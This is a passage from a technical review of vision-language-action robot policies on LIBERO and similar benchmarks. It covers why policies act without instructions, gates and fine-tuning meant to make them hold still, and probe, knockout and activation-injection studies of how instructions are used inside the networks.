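Jang and colleagues conclude that the default task depends on the checkpoint and its training. Their records suggest a more specific explanation. The three checkpoints trained on all four suites default to putting the bowl on the plate, which all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks require, so joint training may have given them many more examples of that task. The two GR00T checkpoints were not trained on Spatial, and neither was the Goal-only OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint that Xie and Alanwar saw turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. No one has tested this explanation by changing the mix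 of demonstrations.

The policies mostly default to the same behavior whether the instruction is blank, "do something" or "xxx". Jang and colleagues write that each checkpoint's most frequent task never changes, but their counts for Evo-1 contradict this. Under "do something", Evo-1 put the bowl on the stove in 42 episodes and on the plate in 41, compared with 12 and 70 under a blank instruction. The one-episode lead is too small to matter, but the rise from 12 to 42 suggests that the wording has some influence. π0.5 also changed how often it put the bowl on the plate, from 119 episodes with a blank instruction to 99 with "do something" and 70 with "xxx". The first object touched varied less than the destination. Evo-1 touched the bowl first in 151 episodes with a blank instruction, 148 with "do something" and 153 with "xxx".

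Defaults also appear on physical robots. *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes more than 300 informal trials of π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0-FAST trained for the robot setup used in the DROID dataset. When the instruction was a long string of random letters, the arm picked up marker pens, which make up 16.67% of the objects in DROID. It repeatedly reached for blocks when the instruction was "xxx". The researchers suggest that the policy turns to the objects most familiar from training. They give no trial counts for the two strings, so the difference between pens and blocks may not be caused by the text.

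### Choosing a task and starting to move

An instruction can determine which task the robot does and whether it does anything at all. Jang and colleagues separated these two effects on the two GR00T checkpoints.

On this suite, the instruction clearly determines which task the robot does. The researchers tested this by giving each scene the instruction for one of the other nine tasks. NVIDIA's checkpoint completed the instructed task in 96.0% of episodes and the researchers' own in 92.0%, almost exactly their success rates with the original instructions. The checkpoints completed the scene's original task in 0.0% and 0.5% of episodes, respectively. With a blank instruction and the same starting states, they had completed the task named in the swapped instruction in only 5.0% and 3.0%.

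To test whether the robot would start moving when given an impossible command, the researchers used six commands that mention objects in the scene, such as "eat the cream cheese", "cut the cream cheese in half" and "throw the bowl at the wall". The robot moved in all 200 episodes with each checkpoint. NVIDIA's checkpoint completed one of the LIBERO tasks in 73.0% of its episodes, and the researchers' own checkpoint did so in 61.0%. The researchers' checkpoint also completed a task in 63.5% of episodes when the command involved an absent object, such as a banana or a refrigerator.

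NVIDIA's checkpoint completed a task more often after an impossible command than after a blank one (73.0% against 43.5%). Familiar words such as "bowl" and "cabinet" may help it select a movement. Some of these completions may also be attempts to follow the command, since a robot told to throw the bowl might begin by picking it up. Jang and colleagues report that the two checkpoints chose different tasks after impossible commands but do not establish why.

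Both GR00T checkpoints have the same architecture, so this contrast needs support from other models. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) provide some support for the part about starting. They altered LIBERO instructions in 1,413 ways so that no action could satisfy them, for example by naming an absent object or asking for something physically infeasible. They then ran eight policies on each altered instruction and on the valid original from the same initial state.

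The altered instructions lowered completion of the original task by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points, depending on the policy. Hou and colleagues also measured how far the gripper closed in on the original target, as a share of its approach in the valid run. The averages ranged from 76.5% to 89.6%, so the drop in success should not be read as partial refusal. Even where a policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the altered one, the gripper covered 59 to 74% of its usual approach on average, and the size of its movements fell by only 13 to 37%. They call this pattern "failed persistence".

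Results vary widely around the average, so the robot may have abandoned the task in some of the failures. The benchmark also includes the LIBERO suites whose layouts reveal the target, so it supports the finding that invalid commands don't stop the robot, but it is weaker evidence on whether they changed its choice of task.

### Why the demonstrations don't teach waiting

Researchers remove motionless steps from training data because policies otherwise freeze. *OpenVLA* reports that every demonstration in the original BridgeData V2 began with an all-zero action. A model trained on that data often predicted zeros and stopped moving, and deleting the first step of each demonstration fixed most cases. RT-2-X, an earlier Google model, had the same problem but could not be retrained for the study, so it was run with its second most likely action instead of its first.

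They also deleted motionless steps from the LIBERO demonstrations and considered this filtering crucial for models like theirs. *VLA-OS* (2025) adopted the same filter for LIBERO. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a method for producing new training data from a robot's failures, still removes idle frames as a standard step.

Putting these steps back would not teach a policy to wait for a task, because the original recordings pair them with valid instructions. The operator was pausing in the middle of a task, so a policy that learned from these steps would stop when the image resembled the pause. GRASP Lab saw something like this when it told π0-FAST-DROID to open a drawer. The policy grasped the handle and then froze. The researchers attribute this to training data in which most frames with a hand on a handle show no movement. To learn when to wait, a policy would need examples of holding still when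 there is no valid request.

### Telling the robot not to move

The simplest safeguard is a rule outside the network that blocks all movement when the instruction is empty. Jang and colleagues calculated that, in their experiments with π0.5, this rule would have prevented all 188 completions under a blank instruction but allowed 180 under "do something" and 173 under "xxx". They therefore tried three ways of making the policies themselves, or a check on their actions, respond when the instruction contains no task.

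When the sentence "if no task is given do not move" was put in front of the instruction, the robot still moved in every episode with all six checkpoints, whether the rest of the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx". With three of them (NVIDIA's GR00T, FastWAM and Evo-1), it completed unrequested tasks more often than without the sentence. Adding the sentence to valid instructions also lowered success on the original tasks from 95.5% to 82.0% for FastWAM, from 92.0% to 80.0% for Evo-1 and from 75.5% to 1.0% for SmolVLA, while π0.5 stayed at 96.0%.

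In five checkpoints, the sentence changed which unrequested task the robot did. The words therefore affected the policies, but only as another input for choosing a movement. One would expect this from training that paired every sentence with a demonstration. A policy trained without conditional sentences has had no chance to learn that "if" introduces a condition.

Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but Hou and colleagues independently tried another, which also failed. Their prompt told eight policies to check whether the task was valid and to hold back if it wasn't. No policy improved on all four measures of movement. The prompt mostly made π0-FAST and OpenVLA worse at carrying out tasks. π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 points less often under invalid instructions, but its success on valid ones fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively.

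Negation may be part of the difficulty. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested requests with exclusions, such as placing any food except the chips on the plate. π0.5 succeeded on 2.60% of these requests in simulation. The researchers then added small layers to the model's language and vision network and trained them to match each negated request to an ordinary request that would satisfy it. Success rose to 88.45% without any new robot demonstrations.

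The repair works because an instruction that excludes an object still leaves the robot a task. "Any food except the chips" can be matched to a request for the hamburger, which π0.5 can already fetch. No ordinary request matches "Do not move", so the same method would need demonstrations of holding still to teach it.

### Checking whether the text changes the movement

The second safeguard computes two action chunks at the start of the episode, one for the given instruction and one for an empty string, from the same images and random noise. If they are nearly the same, the instruction apparently makes no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The distance between the chunks is

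$$d=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\lVert\frac{a_t(l)-a_t(\varnothing)}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

Here H is the number of steps in a chunk, a_t(l) and a_t(∅) are the actions at step t with and without the instruction, and σ is the usual spread of each part of the action. Jang and colleagues set the threshold by giving each policy the same instruction repeatedly with different random noise and taking the distance that 95% of the resulting pairs stayed below.

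For the researchers' GR00T checkpoint, the gate's threshold was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something", 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for a valid instruction. The gate stopped the robot in 199 of 200 episodes with "do something" and 197 of 200 with "xxx", and it allowed 197 of 200 valid instructions. It worked for five of the six checkpoints, wrongly blocking at most 5% of the original instructions. Its perfect score on blank instructions is guaranteed, because the two chunks it compares are then identical.

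π0.5 was the exception. The gate held it still on 22.0% of valid instructions, which lowered its success from 96.0% to 73.5%, and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes. The wrongly blocked instructions came mostly from three tasks, one of which was π0.5's default task. If a person asks for what the robot would do anyway, the instruction may hardly change the first movement, and the gate can't tell that request from silence. In the other five checkpoints, even a request for the default task usually changed the first movement by more than the noise.

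The gate measures whether the text influences the policy, not whether the text is a sensible request. "Throw the bowl at the wall" could pass because it moves the arm towards the bowl. Jang and colleagues write that none of their methods stopped the robot on impossible requests, but they ran the gate and the prefix only with original, blank, neutral and nonsense instructions, so their evidence for this comes from the third method.

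### Training the robot to hold still

For the third method, they fine-tuned a public GR00T checkpoint on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. To supply the examples GR00T had lacked, they replaced the instruction in about 15% of the training samples with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made keeping the arm still the correct action in those samples. They repeated the training with three random seeds and compared the results with those of their ordinary GR00T checkpoint, trained the same way without the replacements.

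The three new checkpoints completed no task in 1,800 episodes with blank, "do something" and "xxx" instructions, while the ordinary checkpoint completed a task in 60.5 to 63.0% of episodes with these instructions. The new checkpoints touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes. Their success rate on the original instructions was 91.5 to 95.0%, about the same as before. The training also worked on neutral sentences that were not in the training data, such as "nice to meet you".

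Whether the arm stayed in place depended on the seed. The first checkpoint met the 5-centimetre standard in 87.5 to 100% of episodes, depending on the input, but the second met it in only 1.0 to 57.0% and the third in 25.0 to 81.0%. The networks produced tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. The second checkpoint's median drift was between 4.8 and 8.1 centimetres, so a slightly looser threshold would have changed its result considerably. The threshold hardly affects the finding that ordinary policies always move, because those policies nearly always touch something. Jang and colleagues introduced the four episode categories after seeing the results.

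None of the three checkpoints ever held still when the command named an absent object. They completed some task in 66 to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the ordinary checkpoint. Each command led to much the same pattern of tasks in all of them. The training had taught the networks to recognize text that doesn't look like a command, but "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" looks like one whether or not there is any ketchup. No command-like sentence in the training data had holding still as the answer, so the training never required the networks to compare the sentence with the scene.

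### One simulated kitchen

Jang and colleagues made all these measurements in one kitchen layout, using checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the default tasks can't be generalized to other scenes. Unprompted movement is probably more widespread, since GRASP Lab saw it on a physical robot whose policy had not been trained on LIBERO. But nobody has yet measured how often a physical robot stays still when given a blank instruction.

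Jang and colleagues suggest that in suites where the scene determines the task, completing it without an instruction would be the intended behaviour. This conflicts with their principle that a robot should act only on an explicit request or on an intention it has explicitly represented. A scene with one trained task makes it easier to guess what someone might want, but it doesn't show that anyone has asked for it.

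## Is the instruction lost inside the network, or read and not used?

When a policy fetches the usual object although the instruction names another, the name may have been lost early in the network, or it may still be present without determining the movement. Several studies from 2026 recorded or altered the internal computations of these policies to find out which, and found that the name survives. How much it affects the movement is harder to establish, because some of their tools measure only what information is present, while others change the computation and observe the effect.

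### Tools for looking inside a policy

The policies are transformers, networks that keep a vector for each image patch, each word or word piece in the instruction, and each position where they compute an action. Each layer updates these vectors, called activations, through attention, which gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions. In π0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and words together. A smaller network, the action expert, computes the movement, using attention to draw on PaliGemma's vectors. OpenVLA-OFT uses one language model for all of this.

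A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as which object the instruction names. If it also works on activations that were not used to train it, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the property. The rest of the network may still not use that property. For example, a probe might recover the colour of the table from a policy whose movements never depend on that colour.

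In activation injection, researchers record the network's activations in one episode and write them over the activations in another. If the robot's behaviour changes accordingly, the injected activations were enough to cause the change. But overwriting activations may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so researchers also inject random vectors of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

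An attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another. If the success rate collapses, the network needed that connection, but the collapse doesn't show which information the connection carried. The network may also fail because the knockout produces activations unlike those in training. If the success rate doesn't collapse, the information may have taken another route.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning, such as "bowl" or "open", but they can confirm this only by switching the feature on or off and watching the robot. The robot can fail even when the reconstructions are accurate. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the action positions, their autoencoders captured more than 95%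 of the variation, but replacing the real activations with these reconstructions cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Researchers can also read an action out of an intermediate layer by applying the network's own output step to that layer's activations. This gives a rough idea of the movement the network would produce if it stopped there, because training prepared only the last layer to feed the output step.

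### "Read but not used" in two versions of one paper

The claim that the language pathway is "read but not used" comes from the abstract of the ICLR 2026 workshop version of the paper by Grant and colleagues. The study covered π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT (a small policy without language input) in more than 25,000 episodes. The prompts could be told apart from the activations with 99.3% accuracy, yet success with an empty prompt did not differ significantly from success with the correct one (p > 0.24).

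A later revision adds X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and more than 420,000 episodes. The probes still classify the prompt with over 99% accuracy, but the claim about behaviour no longer holds in general. The table shows success rates in percent with the correct instruction and with a blank one.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 / 31.6 | 92.6 / 5.8 | 91.0 / 55.0 | 86.4 / 56.6 |
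| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 / 96.0 | 98.0 / 12.0 | 92.0 / 58.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0 / 60.0 | 94.0 / 10.0 | 98.0 / 48.0 | 87.6 / 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 / 70.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | – | 83.0 / 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 / 0.0 | – | – | – |

Only OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object and SmolVLA on the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, performed nearly as well without an instruction. SmolVLA scored 85.0% with the instruction and 82.0% without. Every other comparison shows a loss of at least 16 points. On LIBERO-Goal, no policy exceeded 12% without an instruction, which is the result Jang and colleagues cite.

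Grant and colleagues now conclude that the policies use the prompt only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. This conclusion fits the ranking of the suites better than it fits the size of the losses. On Object, SmolVLA failed all 500 episodes with a blank instruction, even though the layout identifies the item, and π0.5 lost almost two thirds of its success. Unfamiliar text may have disrupted these policies, as it did π0.

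The 99% accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe sorted activations by type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, and an empty string is easy to tell from a sentence. Classifiers trained to identify π0.5's goal peaked at 76.4% accuracy in PaliGemma and 66.4% in the action expert. In OpenVLA-OFT, probes identified the task with at least 97.7% accuracy by layer 8, but a probe can often infer a LIBERO task from the scene alone.

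Negation is the best example of information that is present but doesn't have the right effect. π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes when it was instructed not to, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction.

### Supplying the goal without the instruction

The revised paper also contains the strongest causal evidence that the instruction matters. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of function words, matching the number of tokens so that the rest of the prompt kept its position. They then edited the activations at the instruction's positions in one layer of the vision-language model. One edit replaced those activations with the averages recorded under the true instruction. Another added the difference between the averages under the true instruction and under the filler. As controls, they added a random vector of the same size or used an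 edit from another task.

The table counts episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task. All policies ran on LIBERO-Goal except SmolVLA, which ran on LIBERO-Object. The third row gives the most successful edit for each policy.

| Input | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 91/100 | 86/90 | 46/50 | 30/30 |
| Filler only | 12/150 | 3/100 | 2/90 | 0/50 | 6/30 |
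| Filler with the task's edit | 137/150 | 93/100 | 50/90 | 44/50 | 8/30 |
| Filler with a random edit | 6/150 | 10/100 | 3/90 | 0/150 | 6/30 |
| Filler with another task's edit | 2/150 | 0/100 | 0/90 | 1/150 | 0/30 |

In four of the five policies, the edit made the robot do the task, and in three it worked about as well as the real instruction. The instruction therefore leaves a usable signal in these networks. For π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 was enough to make the robot do the task in 113 of 150 episodes. The researchers had found no effective edit at layers 9 and 13, and infer that the network takes in the instruction early. In OpenVLA-OFT, where images and words share one stack of layers, the same kind of edit failed.

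These edits restored a goal that the policy already pursued under the normal instruction. The researchers did not test whether an edit could override a competing instruction or make π0.5 fetch an unusual object on LIBERO-Object, where it ignores most swapped instructions.

This result changes the interpretation of an older experiment in the same paper. The researchers recorded PaliGemma's activations under the correct prompt and injected them into π0.5 while it had no prompt. Success rose from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object. On Goal the images don't identify the task, so the recorded activations must also have contained the instruction, although the researchers describe the result as visual context dominating the action.

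### Why activations from one task did not transfer to another

The workshop version also reports that transferring activations from one task to another failed in every one of more than 528 pairs. Grant and colleagues repeated the test with more models. For π0.5, they recorded the action expert's activations during one task and injected them at layers 16 and 17 while the robot faced another scene with another instruction. The robot completed the requested task in only 2.6% of 1,968 episodes. Excluding near ties, its movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one 99.6% of the time.

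Failure on the requested task means little by itself, because random vectors caused it too. In a repeat of the random control with 200 episodes, success fell from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to 0% on Object. Resemblance to the recorded task is more informative, since random vectors left it at 45.5%, about chance level.

However, π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two before the output step. Overwriting every action position there replaces almost everything the network has computed, including whatever the images and the instruction contributed. The robot would probably repeat the recorded movement even if the network normally followed every instruction. The effect was also weaker in other policies, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

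The result carried over to a physical UR10e arm running π0.5. When the instruction asked for one task and the injected activations came from the other, the arm did the injected task in 26 of 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. It never did so without injection. After the researchers moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with injected activations went to the old position in all 50 trials, while the ordinary policy went to the object. This is relevant to whether the policies store movements, but it doesn't show that they disregard their instructions.

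### The name of the target on LIBERO-Object

Jiang and colleagues probed the activations of policies in settings where the policies fail to follow a swapped instruction. They combined each of the ten LIBERO-Object layouts with six possible targets, for a total of 60 conditions, and built 36 similar conditions with a physical robot. At each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they averaged the activations over the words of the instruction and trained one probe to identify the named target and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate, before and after fine-tuning.

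The name therefore survives fine-tuning, though it is easy for a probe to recover from the activations of the words "pick up the milk", since "milk" was part of the input. The probe's success shows that the network does not erase the name from these positions, but it is not evidence about the action expert. The scene probe's success is more surprising. The same instructions appear in several scenes, so the word positions must have absorbed information from the images.

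The researchers also read actions out of intermediate layers. They took one successful LIBERO-Object episode per model and recomputed the actions at every decision point with a changed instruction, keeping the images and random noise fixed. An unrelated sentence changed the predicted actions most, the name of another visible object less, and the name of an absent object least. The text therefore affects the computation. But the measure is an average squared difference, so it doesn't show whether the arm's path shifted towards the named object.

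When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention from the words naming the target to the image stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. This hints at what goes wrong, but it is one example, and the researchers say it doesn't establish that attention plays a causal role.

Fine-tuning also reorganized the activations. In a two-dimensional map of the 60 conditions, the base version of π0.5 grouped them by target. After fine-tuning, the first layer still did so, the middle layers grouped them by scene, and the last layers were more scattered. To put numbers on the change, the researchers split the activations into 12 components shared by both versions. They then measured how much of each component's variance only the scene or only the target could explain:

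$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_T \qquad U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S$$

R² is the share of variance that a model explains from the scene (S), the target (T) or both (ST). U_scene and U_target are the shares that only the scene or only the target explains. From layer 2 onwards, U_scene rose and U_target fell in all 12 components. This would happen if the scene had come to determine the choice of target, but also if the network had merely learned to represent the kitchens in more detail. A comparison with LIBERO-Goal, where the same kind of policy does follow swapped instructions, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

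### How much do the instruction's words contribute?

To estimate how much the words feed into the movement, Jiang and colleagues traced what each action position i collects from each source position j:

$$e_{ij}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H_\ell}A^{\ell}_{hij}\left(v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{O,\ell}_{h}\right)\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert_2}$$

Each layer ℓ has several attention heads h. A is the attention weight from position i to position j, v is the vector of content taken from j, and the matrix W^O converts v into the form that the head passes on. Adding the weighted results over all heads and layers gives e_ij, the total vector passed from j to i. The share s_ij is the length of e_ij divided by the summed lengths of the vectors passed to i from all sources. Summing s_ij over the words of the instruction gives the instruction's share.

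| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

The researchers call this contribution weak, but the share doesn't track how much the policy depends on language. For π0.5, it varies by just over two percentage points across the LIBERO suites, although the policy needs the text on Goal and usually overrides the named target on Object. On RoboTwin, where the share is about 1.7%, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence still cut π0.5's success rate by about a third. The formula also counts everything from an image position as the images' contribution, even if that position had already taken in part of the instruction.

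### The instruction can travel through the images

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention in π0.5 and OpenVLA along separate routes and measured success over 200 episodes per suite. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

| Blocked attention in π0.5 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| From actions to text | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
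| Between text and images | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Between text and images, and from actions to text | 10.5 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| From actions to images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Goal, the robot has to know which of ten tasks to do, yet success did not fall when the action positions lost all direct access to the text. Blocking the exchange between text and images instead reduced success to 11.5%, even though the action positions could still attend to the words. The instruction evidently reaches the action positions through the image positions, which receive it before the action expert starts.

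Shi and colleagues conclude that the strong route from images to actions in π0.5 limits the role of language. Their Goal results suggest instead that the image route carries the language information. If so, the policy could depend completely on the instruction even with the small direct contribution from the words that Jiang and colleagues measured.

Blocking both routes should leave the network with almost no information from the instruction. On all four suites, the resulting success rates are within six points of those Zhan and colleagues measured for π0.5 with an empty instruction. This agreement between two unrelated methods makes it more likely that the Goal result comes from missing information rather than general damage.

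The Long suite shows why knockouts shouldn't be interpreted too simply. Blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to 0%, but also hiding the text from the action positions raised it to 71.5%. Removing information can't explain that improvement, so the words processed without the images probably gave the action expert misleading input. Formatting may matter too. Blocking only the instruction's words during action generation lowered success by an average of 1.3 points across the four suites, far too little to account for the fall from 93.5% to 39.0% on Long under a wider block. That block apparently also covered a start marker and a line break, which carry no task information.

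OpenVLA depends on its text differently. Its image patches come before the prompt and cannot attend to it, so information from the prompt can't reach the actions through the patches in the same way. Hiding the text from the action positions reduced success to zero on all four suites. This doesn't prove that OpenVLA follows instructions, because the block also hides the fixed question around the instruction. Also, a robot that lacked only the task should still have succeeded in some episodes where the layout identifies the task. Shi and colleagues caution that a knockout tests necessity under one particular intervention and should not be equated with an ordinary failure.

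### When in an episode the text matters

An average over a whole episode can hide a short period in which the instruction determines what the robot does. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages and found that success fell by 30 to 50%. To find the steps where this happened, the paper calculated how strongly a small change in the word vectors or in the image vectors would alter the predicted action at each step, then divided the word effect by the image effect. A high ratio marks a step as sensitive to language.

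Some steps depended strongly on language and accounted for most of the failures, while others hardly depended on it at all. This fits the suggestion by Kim and colleagues that the instruction may matter only at one moment.

The ratio alone would be weak evidence, since it describes tiny changes to the input and swapping the instruction is a large one. But Dong and colleagues also intervened during episodes. Their method finds the most similar activations recorded under English instructions and moves the current ones towards them, according to how sensitive the step is. This substantially improved success with translated instructions, without retraining. The translated words had therefore disturbed the network at steps where a correction could still help.

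### Removing layers from the language model

*Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) tests how much of its language model a policy needs. The researchers deleted whole layers from π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies, then fine-tuned each shortened network and measured whether its performance recovered. OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.3% on LIBERO after losing half of its language model's layers, compared with 95.0% for the full network with the same amount of fine-tuning. Keeping only two layers was enough to match the full network.

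This result shows that LIBERO requires little language processing, and *Drop-Then-Recovery* suggests that current benchmarks only weakly test deeper understanding. It doesn't show that the original policy ignored its instructions, because the shortened network could have learned a new way of using them. The deleted layers also process OpenVLA-OFT's images, so removing them affects more than language.

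## Why does training produce policies that can do without the instruction?

In most robot data, the scene alone is enough to identify the task, so a network that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that uses it.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with conditional entropy. H(l|v) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the instruction l that remains once the images v are given. It limits the information that the instruction and the action a can share beyond what the images already contain:

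$$I(l;a\mid v)=H(l\mid v)-H(l\mid a,v)\le H(l\mid v)$$

When the images determine the instruction, H(l|v) is zero and so is I(l;a|v), which Lian and colleagues call information collapse. Using the words then can't lower the training loss, but it doesn't raise it either, so a model can still learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the images capture. Lian and colleagues go too far when they write that information collapse prevents this. The training data contain no example of a swapped instruction in such a layout, so they don't determine what p(a|v,l) should be in that case. The network's response is an extrapolation, and two networks with equal training loss can extrapolate differently.

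### Ten tasks in ten layouts or in one

Suppose a dataset contains ten equally common tasks. If each task has its own layout, the layout identifies the task, so the instruction adds 0 bits of information about the task. If all ten share one layout, the instruction initially adds log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

Those bits aren't all needed at once. Suppose that, much as in LIBERO-Goal, four of the ten tasks begin with grasping the bowl, two with grasping the wine bottle, and the other four with touching four different things. The information needed to choose the first object is

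$$0.4\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.4}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2}+4\times0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}=2.32\text{ bits}$$

The remaining 1.00 bit, on average, concerns the destination. The table gives the bits that the instruction still adds at each moment.

| Moment | Ten layouts | One layout |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arm moves | 0 | 3.32 |
| Gripper holds the bowl | 0 | 2.00 |
| Gripper holds the wine bottle | 0 | 1.00 |
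| Gripper touches one of the other four objects | 0 | 0 |

The instruction supplies only a small part of the information the network has to predict in a demonstration. The LIBERO-Goal training set that Xie and Alanwar used has 52,042 frames in 428 demonstrations, or about 122 frames each. If the image at every step still shows which choices the arm has made, the instruction supplies at most 3.32 bits per demonstration, or about 0.027 bits per frame. The figure is somewhat higher for a policy that predicts chunks of actions, because the same choice appears in several overlapping chunks. Even so, a network that ignored the text would have only a slightly higher training loss, but its success rate on LIBERO-Goal would be about 10% instead of above 90%. A small difference in loss therefore doesn't show that a robot can succeed without the instruction.

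### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues masked the instruction throughout training to measure how much a policy can learn from the images alone. The policy joined the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to a GR00T-style action network, and they compared it with the same design trained on instructions.

The first of three experiments used simulated data from a humanoid robot for training and 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, for testing. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the ordinary one in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, or 1,200 per policy, chance could produce that gap. The gap varied widely between tasks. The policy without instructions scored 26% against the ordinary policy's 60% when moving objects from a plate to a bowl, but 70% against 46% when putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing the cabinet. Both policies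 failed in more than half of their trials, perhaps often because they lacked manipulation skill, which would hide some of the benefit of language.

In the second experiment, they trained both versions on all four LIBERO suites. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' policy, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
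| The same design, trained and tested without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

The 9.8% on Goal matches the one-layout example's prediction for a policy that completes one of ten tasks every time. The losses of 7.6 points on Spatial and 6.0 on Long are small, but they show that the text still helped there. A few Long tasks share a scene, which may explain the loss on that suite.

A network trained without text has to infer the task from the images, so its success rate estimates how well a policy can do from vision alone. Removing the text at test time instead measures how well a network trained with text performs without it. On Object, the policy that never received instructions scored 99.6%, whereas π0, which was trained with them, scored 43.4% when Zhan and colleagues replaced them with "do something". The two models differ in design, but the gap suggests that π0 hadn't learned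 to choose its actions from the images alone, although the images were sufficient.

Lian and colleagues conclude from their pilots that standard VLA models often learn a vision-only policy. The pilots show that such a policy would do well on three of the four suites, but not that the ordinary policy is vision-only, because the researchers trained the two separately and didn't give the ordinary one blank or swapped instructions.

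Their third experiment uses real robot data from BridgeData V2 and Google's Fractal dataset. The policy without instructions ended training with an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary one. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and infer that the images allow shortcuts even in diverse data. But 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, and the LIBERO-Goal calculation shows that even a much smaller gap can matter. In SimplerEnv, which simulates the real robot setups, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary one averaged 55.2% success, so the ordinary policy can't have been a vision-only policy of that kind.

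Policies may still learn shortcuts from large mixed datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes these shortcuts to limited variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets. A policy could then use a laboratory's table or lighting to narrow down the task almost as well as it can with a LIBERO layout.

Lian and colleagues also tried to measure H(l|v) on LIBERO-Goal by testing how well each trained network predicts the instruction from the images. Their ordinary policy had a prediction loss of 8.51 nats per word piece (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and they call it overconfident because their improved version scored 9.47. For a six-word instruction, 8.51 nats per word is about 51 nats in total, whereas the true uncertainty among ten equally likely instructions is 2.3 nats. Both networks are far too uncertain for these numbers to show that the ordinary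 one infers the instruction from the scene. The numbers more likely reflect how much of its ability to produce text each network lost in robot training. Lian and colleagues demonstrate such damage separately with a baseline that answers questions in gibberish.

### One instruction for many frames

A second explanation is that a demonstration contains many frames, each with its own image and action, but only one instruction. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a demonstration of T frames makes the visual and action content at least T times as diverse as the language. An action network that starts from random values then learns to predict movements from the images, and in doing so sends misleading updates into the pretrained vision-language model that damage that model's grasp of language. In an earlier paper, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025)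 called the problem modality imbalance, and Fang and colleagues also blame it for the failures they measured.

The number of frames per instruction can't be the cause on its own. LIBERO-Goal has about 122 frames for every instruction, and policies trained on it follow swapped instructions almost perfectly.

The derivation in *APT* doesn't use T either. It assumes that nearly every image determines its instruction, so that H(l|v) is at most a small number ε. From this it follows that

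$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}+\varepsilon$$

where L_VLA is the lowest possible loss with the instruction and L_VA the lowest possible loss without it. This is the information argument again, with the added claim that training drifts towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. The length of a demonstration matters only because it spreads the instruction's few bits over more frames.

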